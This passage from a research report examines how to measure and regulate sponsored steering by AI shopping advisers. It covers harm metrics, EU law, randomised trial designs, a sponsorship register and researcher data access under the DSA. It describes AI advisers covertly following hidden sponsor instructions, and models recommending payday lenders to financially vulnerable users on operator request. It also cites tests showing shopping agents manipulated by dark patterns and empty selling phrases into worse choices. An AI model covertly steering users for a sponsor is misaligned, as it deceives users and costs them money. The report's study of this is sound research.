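4. Meals also raise costs, because many of the extra prescriptions replace generics with brands that cost about seven times as much.
5. The benefit to the additional statin patients outweighs the extra cost, provided that people undervalue statins by enough.

The table shows how large the undervaluation must be for the argument to hold. The last column includes what insurers pay, on the assumption that patients eventually bear this cost through premiums or taxes.

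| Assumed undervaluation per month | Effect of meals on patients, counting only their own payments | Effect including insurers' costs |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Harm | Harm |
| $46 | Break even | Harm |
| $225 | Benefit | Break even |
| $368 (the team's estimate) | Benefit | Benefit |

The same lunches and extra prescriptions therefore count as harmful in the first row and beneficial in the last. No one can tell from the prescribing data which row is right, so the team had to bring in outside clinical evidence.

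That evidence has some support. American cardiology guidelines implied that statin use should rise by 24%, far more than the 5% increase due to meals. The team also calculated that its conclusion would hold if 61% of the patients got the full benefit seen in the trial and the rest got none.

The weak point is that patients who get a statin only because their doctor was given lunch may have less to gain than the people in the trial, who had heart disease, other artery disease or diabetes. Some people also decline statins because they dislike the side effects, and the calculation would count that reasonable preference as an error. Finally, the comparison is between meals and no meals, but a visitor with nothing to sell might persuade the same doctors to prescribe a generic statin, with the same health benefit at a fraction of the cost.

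Grennan and colleagues don't extend the result to other drugs, and they point to the marketing of OxyContin as a case with devastating effects. Still, their statin argument shows that a commercial nudge can help people who would otherwise buy too little of something. An AI adviser that pushed a sponsored bicycle helmet might do some good, but showing that would take independent evidence about helmets, just as the statin argument needed a clinical trial. For most things people buy, there is no such evidence.

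### Two flights and the price of a nudge

The simplest measure of harm from an AI adviser is the extra price a user pays for the same thing. Wu and colleagues designed their flight test around this, with a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise equal one. They wrote the value of a purchase to the user as

U = V − c/w

where V is what the flight is worth to her, c its price and w her total wealth. If two flights are equally good, V is the same for both, and the loss from booking the dearer one is the price difference divided by her wealth.

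Suppose two flights leave at the same time with the same baggage allowance, one for 400 euros and a sponsored one for 780. Suppose also that 10% of users book the sponsored flight after neutral advice and 35% do after steered advice. For every 1,000 users, the steering changes 250 bookings and costs those travellers 380 euros each, or 95,000 euros in total. If the booking company earns a 10% commission, it receives 78 euros on each of those tickets, about a fifth of what the traveller loses. The loss is 19% of the wealth of a traveller who has 2,000 euros, but 0.19% for one who has 200,000.

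Few real products are identical, which weakens this measure. If the sponsored flight leaves at nine instead of six in the morning, some travellers would pay more for it, so the researcher cannot tell how much of the 380 euros is a loss.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used another method to put a price on influence. They gave AI models two matched products, added a selling phrase to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it no more than half the time. The smallest premium that did this is the phrase's price equivalent. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the phrase in at least 95% of trials for each of six phrases, so the phrases looked equally strong. Their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a pair of $100 headphones.

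These sums show how much more an agent would tolerate paying, not what any buyer paid, so they are not losses. Buecheler and colleagues also warn against reading them as proof of irrational bias. A phrase like "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be true and useful. Paying extra is hard to defend, however, when the wording adds no information. The models accepted one of the largest premiums for a product described as kept by nine in ten buyers over one described as returned by one in ten, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

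### Worse on every count

A researcher can also avoid weighing price against quality by setting up a choice in which one option is clearly best. In *CAVEAT*, each request states what the user needs and prefers, and exactly one product meets every requirement and is best on every preference. The agents bought that product 78.6% of the time in a neutral shop and 17.3% of the time when the same shop used techniques such as sponsored placement, costs revealed late and claims of scarcity. The neutral shop is needed for comparison because the agents made the wrong choice about a fifth of the time even without steering.

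The 61-point fall overstates what the same techniques would do in a typical shop, because the shop never favoured the best product, so every user it persuaded ended up with a worse one. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues instead chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average. A real sponsor's product will sometimes be the best one for the user, and a researcher would have to find out how often.

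This measure also treats all mistakes alike. Buying a laptop that is 10 grams heavier than the best one counts the same as buying one that costs $300 more. And it covers only what the user stated. In Li's headphone example, the shopper's most important feature never came up in the conversation.

### Ratings, regret and returns

Zac and Gal used product ratings, which are easy to collect, to check whether shoppers who spent more got better clothes. But ratings reflect what other buyers thought, usually of a product they chose for themselves, so a trail shoe can have 4.8 stars and still be wrong for someone who runs on roads.

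Regret after disclosure seems closer to what matters to the user, but people may give up a good choice because they resent having been manipulated, as some in the bookshop probably did. Regret can also miss a bad choice, because a traveller who overpaid by 380 euros will regret it only if somebody tells her about the cheaper flight. Satisfaction can mislead too. People who used the bookshop's chatbots enjoyed the experience more than those who used search, but were no more confident that their book was a good fit.

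Returns are a useful measure because they record something buyers do. The chatbot did not increase returns on the shopping platform that Fang and colleagues studied. But to return a product, a buyer has to notice a fault and take the trouble to send it back. Many flights and loans can't be returned, and someone who paid too much for a good pair of shoes has little reason to suspect they overpaid.

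### Distance from unsteered advice

The remaining option is to compare what people chose with what they would have chosen after talking to the same adviser without the sponsor, but this baseline is unstable. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 replies to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request.

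A researcher therefore needs many replies from each version, and even then the difference between them measures only influence. To call that influence harmful, the researcher must also show that the unsteered advice was better, but an unsteered model may have its own bias towards famous brands.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the buyer ends up worse off even though the assistant keeps the best product on its shortlist and ranks it first. The other products on the list affect which features stand out to her, and she gives those features too much weight.

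Some audits instead score each choice with a formula for the user's welfare. *TourMart* (2026), an audit of AI travel agents that earn commissions, fixes such a formula in advance and varies how strongly the agent's message can affect it. The measured steering is weak, substantial or at its maximum, depending on those settings. Fixing the formula makes tests comparable, but the researcher's assumptions determine what counts as a loss. Li warns that a fall in the invented scores for the headphones does not measure a fall in anyone's welfare.

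### What EU law requires

European consumer law can treat a commercial practice as unfair without proof that the buyer lost anything. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A practice is unfair if it is likely to affect the average consumer in this way and also falls short of the care expected of an honest trader.

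This is a counterfactual test, so a randomised comparison with an unsteered adviser would be the most direct evidence. Measuring whether people noticed the steering would help to show whether their decisions were informed. A result like the bookshop's, where the chatbot changed many choices and few people noticed, would therefore be highly relevant even though the books were no worse. The decision need not be a purchase. In the *Trento Sviluppo* case of 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held that deciding to enter a shop can count, so deciding to visit a seller's website plausibly could too.

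The directive sets no percentage, and its preamble says the average consumer test is not statistical. A court could find a practice unfair without any experiment, or decide that a small measured effect isn't enough. The directive also bans some practices outright, including search results that hide payments for a higher ranking. If an adviser's list of products counts as search results, a regulator would need to prove only the hidden payment.

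Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is much narrower. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour, and its wording about informed decisions is almost the same. But the distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. The preamble adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

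Proof of influence is therefore not enough under the AI Act. The extra price paid for the same item is probably the most useful measure, because a court can compare it with what the buyer could afford. Showing that the buyer chose an option that was worse on every stated criterion would also help, if the researcher could show how much worse it was. Ratings and returns would add little, and regret would mostly show that people objected to the steering. Article 5 sets no minimum sum, so it is unclear whether 380 euros on a flight would qualify.

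A separate part of Article 5 covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Promoting payday lenders to users in financial trouble, as most models did, looks like the closest case. A 500-euro loan for one month might cost 5 euros at a bank and 125 euros at such a lender, and a borrower who can't repay on time will owe more. The tests showed that the models would recommend these loans when an operator asked them to, but not that this would lead anyone to take one instead of borrowing more cheaply or not at all.

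## Designing a study of a deployed assistant

The most direct way to learn whether steering changes purchases would be to turn a sponsor's instruction on for some users of a working adviser, leave it off for others, and track what both groups buy. None of the studies described so far did this. An operator could run this trial fairly easily, because technology companies routinely test new features on random groups of users. Outsiders need the operator's help or must use a weaker method.

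### What the trial would change

Suppose a maker of running shoes pays an adviser's operator. Before each conversation, the operator gives the model an instruction, hidden from the user, to favour that maker's shoes when they fit the request. In the trial, a random half of users get the adviser with that instruction, and the other half get the adviser without it. Everyone gets the same model, catalogue and labelled advertising card below the answer. A trial that withheld only the card would measure the effect of the advertisement, not the effect of the hidden instruction.

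An operator that wants to measure the effects of both the instruction and the card could split users into four groups: instruction and card, instruction only, card only, and neither. Every user then helps to measure both effects. Detecting whether the card strengthens or weakens the steering takes more users, about four times as many if that interaction is the same size as the steering effect.

The operator should randomly assign each user, rather than each conversation, to steered or neutral answers. Otherwise a shoe buyer might see the sponsored pair praised on Monday, get a neutral answer on Thursday and buy the pair on Friday. That sale would count toward the neutral condition, and the study would underestimate the effect of steering. Where several people share an account, the operator should assign the whole household to the same condition.

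The analysis should start from each user's first question about running shoes. Both groups ask it before the adviser has given them different advice about shoes, so the people who ask are comparable. An intention-to-treat comparison, which includes everyone who asked, will understate the effect on people who read the answer, but it doesn't require guessing who read it.

At that first question, the system could also generate both replies, send one and store the other. Comparing the two replies across users would show how often the instruction changes the advice, separately from whether the advice changes the purchase. This works only for the first reply, because the user's next message depends on the reply she read.

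Data on purchases should come from shop or payment records. A card statement shows that a user spent 120 euros at a sports shop, but usually not which shoes she bought. The shop's own records include the shoes but not her purchases elsewhere. A good trial would combine the two, subtract returns, and record the price and how well the shoes fit her request, so that researchers can look for harm as well as influence. It would also count rivals' sales, to show how much of any increase in sales was taken from rivals and how much was new buying.

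Follow-up should last for months, since the Practice Fusion alert seems to have changed doctors' habits for years after the company removed it. After six months, the operator could remove the steering instruction for a random half of the steered users. If those users still bought the sponsored brand more often than the holdout group did, the steering would have created a habit. The holdout group has to stay unsteered throughout, and users should enter the trial when they open an account, because existing users may already have habits from earlier steering.

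What the adviser learns from one group must not affect its recommendations to the other. If the model is trained on sales to steered users and starts recommending the sponsored shoe to everybody, the holdout gets steered too and the measured difference shrinks. Asking users whether they noticed the steering could also spoil the trial by making them suspicious, so that survey should go only to a small random sample, and the purchase analysis should exclude them.

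### How many users it takes

Suppose 2% of the people who ask about running shoes would buy the sponsored pair without steering. The table applies the usual sample-size rule to three of the medical estimates, with an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Relative rise in buyers | Source of the figure | Users per group | If the records miss half of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Meals and branded statins | 6,800 | 13,700 |
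| 5.9% | The Practice Fusion alert | 225,000 | 455,000 |
| 2.2% | A first payment to a doctor | 1.6 million | 3.3 million |

A 34% relative increase raises the share of buyers from 2% to 2.68%, while a 2.2% relative increase raises it to 2.044%. The first increase is about 15.5 times the second. Because the required sample grows with the square of that ratio, a study designed to detect the smaller increase needs a sample about 240 times as large.

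The 34% reflects whole relationships between doctors and companies, so it is closer to what a long study with a holdout from the start would measure. The 2.2% covers only the first six months of payments, which makes it closer to the result of a short trial. Of the three, only the alert involved software, so its 5.9% is probably the most sensible starting point for planning, although the alert used fixed text and promoted an addictive drug.

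Choosing the optimistic benchmark could leave the study far too small. If an operator enrolled 6,800 users per group and the true rise was 2.2%, it would get a significant result only slightly more often than if steering did nothing. The estimate would have to reach about 24%, more than ten times the true rise, to be significant. The operator could then report its numbers accurately and still present the likely null result as proof that its steering is harmless.

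Users also have to agree to share their purchase records. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to also share their records from a website where they did paid research tasks, and 425 (55%) agreed. At that rate, the trial would have to approach about 12,000 users per group to detect the largest effect and 2.9 million to detect the smallest. Bank records may well be harder to get than a list of completed surveys, so these estimates could be too low. Researchers should ask for the records before assigning users to groups, so that the steering can't influence who agrees.

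A trial just large enough to detect the sponsor's gain would be too small to separate diversion from expansion. Suppose 10% of users would buy some pair of running shoes anyway, and steering raises the share who buy the sponsor's shoes from 2% to 2.68%. If all the extra sales are expansion, total buyers rise to 10.68% of users, and detecting that rise takes about 31,000 users per group. If half are expansion, the rise is smaller and detecting it takes about 125,000 per group.

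ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). If 1% of them asked about running shoes during the trial, that would be 1.6 million people, only enough for one of the two groups needed to detect a 2.2% rise, so the operator would have to pool the results for many sponsored products. It could keep the holdout fairly small, though. When nearly everybody else is steered, that large group adds hardly any random error, so the holdout needs only half the number in the table.

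### A population estimate without a trial

Until somebody runs such a trial, a rough estimate of the money involved has to come from multiplication:

changed sales = commercial conversations × share steered × extra purchases per steered conversation × value of a purchase

The inputs below are invented and describe one adviser in one medium-sized country. The last column shows how the middle estimate changes when only that row's factor moves between its low and high values.

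| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Changed sales per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial conversations per year | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million | €0.4–1.6 million |
| Share steered | 1% | 4% | 20% | €0.2–4 million |
| Extra purchases per 100 steered conversations | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | €0.08–8 million |
| Value of a purchase | €20 | €40 | €80 | €0.4–1.6 million |

If every factor takes its middle value, steering changes 20,000 purchases worth €800,000 in total, though the buyers did not necessarily lose anything. The total value is €5,000 if every factor is low and €160 million if every factor is high.

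The effect per conversation contributes most to that range, because its high value is a hundred times its low value. The low value is close to the rough figure of one extra purchase per 1,800 recommendations derived from the browsing panel of Iannelli and Ai. The high value is based on the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where telling the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored picks by 34 percentage points, and on the assumption that one real conversation in seven ends in a purchase. If a trial narrowed the effect to between 0.4 and 0.6 purchases per 100 conversations, the range would shrink to between €40,000 and €19 million. Most of the remaining range would come from uncertainty about the share of conversations that are steered, which the operator could look up.

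The multiplication also assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose half the conversations concern €10 purchases and half concern €70 purchases, for an average of €40. If sponsors pay to steer only the expensive half, the true total is 75% higher than the formula gives. Repeated conversations can make the formula's total too high. Someone who asks about running shoes five times still buys one pair, so applying the effect of a first conversation to all five would count up to five changed purchases. Estimating the effect per user avoids this, which is another reason to randomise users.

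### What outsiders can do

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers study social media when the platforms won't let them run experiments. Controlled surveys are precise but unlike ordinary use, and simulations are easy to scale up but rely on assumptions that often can't be tested. Partnerships with platforms avoid some of these problems, but they are rare and the platforms choose their partners. Studies of AI advisers face much the same limits.

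A browser add-on comes closest to a real trial. Volunteers install it, and it alters the adviser's answers on their screens before they read them. For a random half of the volunteers, it might hide the sponsored card or move the first product in the list to third place. The researcher then sees what the volunteers click on and, with permission, what they buy.

The add-on can't remove steering that nobody can detect. Replacing a slanted paragraph with a neutral one would require knowing what the adviser would have written without the sponsor. Substituting another model's answer would turn the study into a comparison of two models. Edits can also make the conversation inconsistent. If the add-on deletes a shoe recommendation and the adviser's next message mentions "the first pair above", the volunteer will notice. Most add-ons work in desktop browsers and miss people who use the adviser's phone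 app. People who install research software may also be more wary of advertising than most, which would make the effect look too small.

Donated chat histories show what advisers told people in ordinary use. Sehgal and colleagues studied workers' use of ChatGPT in paid research tasks. They matched the histories of 408 people to 712,930 completed tasks and found ChatGPT's help in 1% of them. Of these assisted tasks, 64% came from 21 people. If shopping with an adviser is similarly concentrated, results from a panel of this size could depend on a couple of dozen heavy users.

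About three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services more than once a month, and the study didn't collect those histories. In a shopping study, someone with no recorded advice about shoes may therefore have got some from Gemini. People who refused to share the second set of records used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed, which slightly eases the concern about selection bias. The larger problem for measuring steering is that a history contains the adviser's answers but not the sponsor's instructions, so a researcher could see that the adviser praised one shoe without knowing why.

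A study of a staggered launch, like the one Kaiser and Schulze used, needs no volunteers. If an operator later adds sponsored recommendations to its assistant's answers country by country, researchers could make the same kind of comparison. The main source of bias is other changes that happen at the same time, because companies often release new models and features to countries in the same order. An operator could remove much of that bias by randomizing the launch order, preferably across many regions instead of a few countries.

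Audits are the best way for outsiders to estimate how many conversations are steered. A researcher sends the adviser thousands of shopping requests from test accounts and looks for brands that appear more often than they would without a sponsor. That baseline is hard to set because models recommend some brands more than others even when nobody is paying. A sudden rise in a brand's appearances on the day its contract begins would be good evidence, but the researcher would have to know the date. Test accounts also lack the months of past conversations that an operator might use to choose whom to steer, so an audit could find nothing while real users get slanted advice.

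Researchers could also build their own adviser on a model that anybody can download, and offer it to the public for several months. They would control the instruction completely. Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend something similar for social media, using networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can supply their own ranking systems. The adviser's users would again be unusual, and they might trust a university's assistant more than a company's. But the service could measure real purchases over months, which neither the bookshop nor an audit could do.

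### Steering people against their interest

In most versions of their bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsors only afterwards, which seems reasonable because participants stood to lose very little. In a six-month trial that did the same, a shoe buyer would learn she had been steered only after wearing the shoes, and someone who took out an expensive loan might already have missed a payment.

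Researchers could ask users for consent in advance without revealing which group each person is in. Users might agree that, for the next six months, some recommendations may favour a sponsor. This warning could make them resist, but most of the influence in the bookshop study remained despite a warning and labels, so a general warning would not necessarily remove the effect. Selection is probably the bigger problem, because people who mind being steered will refuse to take part.

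Some trials shouldn't take place even with consent. A trial that steered people towards payday lenders like those in the model tests is a clear example, because the people most likely to accept the advice are those it would hurt most. For ordinary products, researchers could limit the damage by allowing the adviser to favour a sponsored item only if it meets the user's stated needs and costs little more than the alternatives, and by refunding any difference afterwards. An independent board could stop the trial if losses passed an agreed limit. These precautions would make the trial safer but less informative about steering towards bad products. In the EU, a company that hid paid recommendations could break consumer law even if it did so for research.

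An operator that already steers its users can avoid most of these problems by switching the steering off for a random group, rather than introducing it to people who had none. Nobody then gets worse advice because of the research. Linking purchases to accounts would still require permission, and the researchers would have to decide what to do if the results showed that users who were still being steered were losing money.

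A trial that removes the steering instruction for existing users will underestimate its effect, because those users keep habits from earlier steering. Assigning new users from the day they join avoids this problem, but finding enough people takes longer. If an operator doesn't steer its answers, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT, there is no instruction to remove, and inspecting the instructions and training would be more useful than a trial.

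### A register of sponsorship

Open Payments is useful because researchers can link the doctors it names to insurance claims, but a register for AI advisers couldn't publish the names of users. It could instead publish enough about each arrangement for outsiders to know what to look for and when. Each entry would need:

- the seller that benefits, or the operator itself if it favours its own products, and what the seller pays, including commissions;
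- the text of the instruction, or a description of any training or change in ranking that has the same purpose;
- the dates, countries, topics and groups of users to which it applies, and the version of the model;
- the number of conversations affected, and the number of users in any holdout.

Open Payments leaves out some kinds of influence, such as sales visits without food, and these gaps suggest some of the fields. A register that recorded only payments would miss an operator that favours its own products. The Practice Fusion alert named no brand, so entries would also have to cover instructions that promote a whole category in which the sponsor sells most of the products. Because a model can acquire a preference in training, an entry that listed no instructions wouldn't prove the advice was neutral.

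A researcher who knew when and where each commercial arrangement began could compare sales before and after, using places without the arrangement as controls. Exact dates would also make audits far more powerful. Records of which user saw which steered answer would have to stay private, accessible only to approved researchers.

A register might also reduce steering by exposing it, but the medical evidence gives little reason to count on that. Drug companies had to report all the payments that Carey and colleagues studied, and prescribing still rose after a first payment. Disclosure didn't end the payments or their influence, but it's hard to tell from these data whether it reduced them, because Open Payments covered the whole country from the start and the law that made payments public also created the record of them.

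Hospital policies provide only weak evidence about the effect of disclosure alone, because the centres where Eisenberg and colleagues found the largest fall in opioid prescribing also limited gifts, speaking fees and sales visits. In the Munich gift experiment, telling clients about the gift did not significantly reduce its effect. Patients and people shopping with an AI adviser often don't see disclosures when they make a decision, because a patient would have to look up her doctor before an appointment and a shopper would have to search a register before buying. The register would mainly be useful to researchers, journalists and regulators.

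The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, will require OpenAI to publish a repository of the advertisements in ChatGPT. The repository should cover the cards below the answers, but it is less clear that it would cover an unlabelled instruction inside the advice.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These duties include giving data to researchers under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

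Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 12 lets researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, collect data that are publicly accessible on the service. This helps with public social media posts, but ChatGPT's answers are mostly visible only to the person who asked. Paragraph 4 lets vetted researchers request internal data, provided the research helps detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what the company does about them. The law lists harm to consumer protection among these risks, so a study of commercial steering could plausibly qualify.

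The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), which sets out the procedure for requesting internal data, lists examples of what researchers can ask for, including what individual users saw, how the company targets advertisements, what advertisers pay per click, the results of A/B tests, and the prices and quantities of goods sold through the service. A researcher with all of these could do most of the analysis described above, if the company had already run a suitable test. But a company can object that the requested data don't exist, so researchers can use Article 40 to get access to past experiments but not to demand a new one.

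The rules also may not cover all of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the classification is based on the search function, while many conversations involve no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, the rules could cover shopping advice that comes with web links but not advice the model gives without searching.

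Getting approval has been slow. The national regulators that assess applications had received 49 by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some concerned advertising transparency or AI features. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, had filed one of the first, to find out how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI summaries. No request for internal data had succeeded by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

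In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) detail the rejection of their team's application for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania. They applied on the day the application website opened and waited almost four months for an answer. The application failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator didn't accept their proof that they worked full time at two universities, because the documents were in the wrong language. They also hadn't justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that their security was adequate. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Regulators have 80 working days to decide and can extend that, so a team applying for ChatGPT data in early January could wait until late April or later.

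Many platforms would prefer to keep the data and analyse it themselves. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, report that some suggested letting researchers state hypotheses for the platforms to test. This would protect users' data, but the researchers couldn't check what the platform did. Their example is a joint study by Meta and outside academics during the 2020 American election. Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms, and the published research did not reveal this, so its platforms looked better at limiting misinformation than they normally were. An operator could likewise reduce its steering during a trial. Researchers would therefore need a record of every change to the instructions, and the delegated regulation includes changelogs among the data they can request.

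The platforms' concern about privacy is legitimate. People tell AI advisers about illnesses, debts and divorces, and removing names from a conversation doesn't make it anonymous. A request for a wheelchair-accessible flat near a particular school may identify a family, and linking it to purchases would reveal even more. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data to paying customers. That weakens their claim to be protecting users, but a leak would be just as harmful. In a separate dispute about sharing its search data with rival chatbots, Google called the proposed privacy safeguards "dangerously ineffective", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*.

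A randomised trial needs much less personal data than an observational study. In an observational study, researchers need each user's past searches, purchases and conversations to try to account for targeting, and the Facebook studies showed that even thousands of details about each user may not be enough. The main analysis of a randomised trial needs only the user's group, the date of the first relevant question, and what the user bought and for how much. The operator could therefore keep the conversations to itself, and researchers could analyse the remaining data on a secure system and take away only totals for large groups.

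Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way, because the sponsor's instruction is part of what the study tests. A rival could learn a lot from its exact wording, the price a sponsor paid, or which products are easiest to promote. Under the delegated regulation, commercial concerns are a reason to tighten the conditions of access, not an automatic reason to refuse it. Vetted researchers might read the instructions on the operator's premises, publish a description of them, and release sponsors' names or prices only after a delay. They would still have to publish the size of the effect, even if the operator would most like to keep that figure secret.
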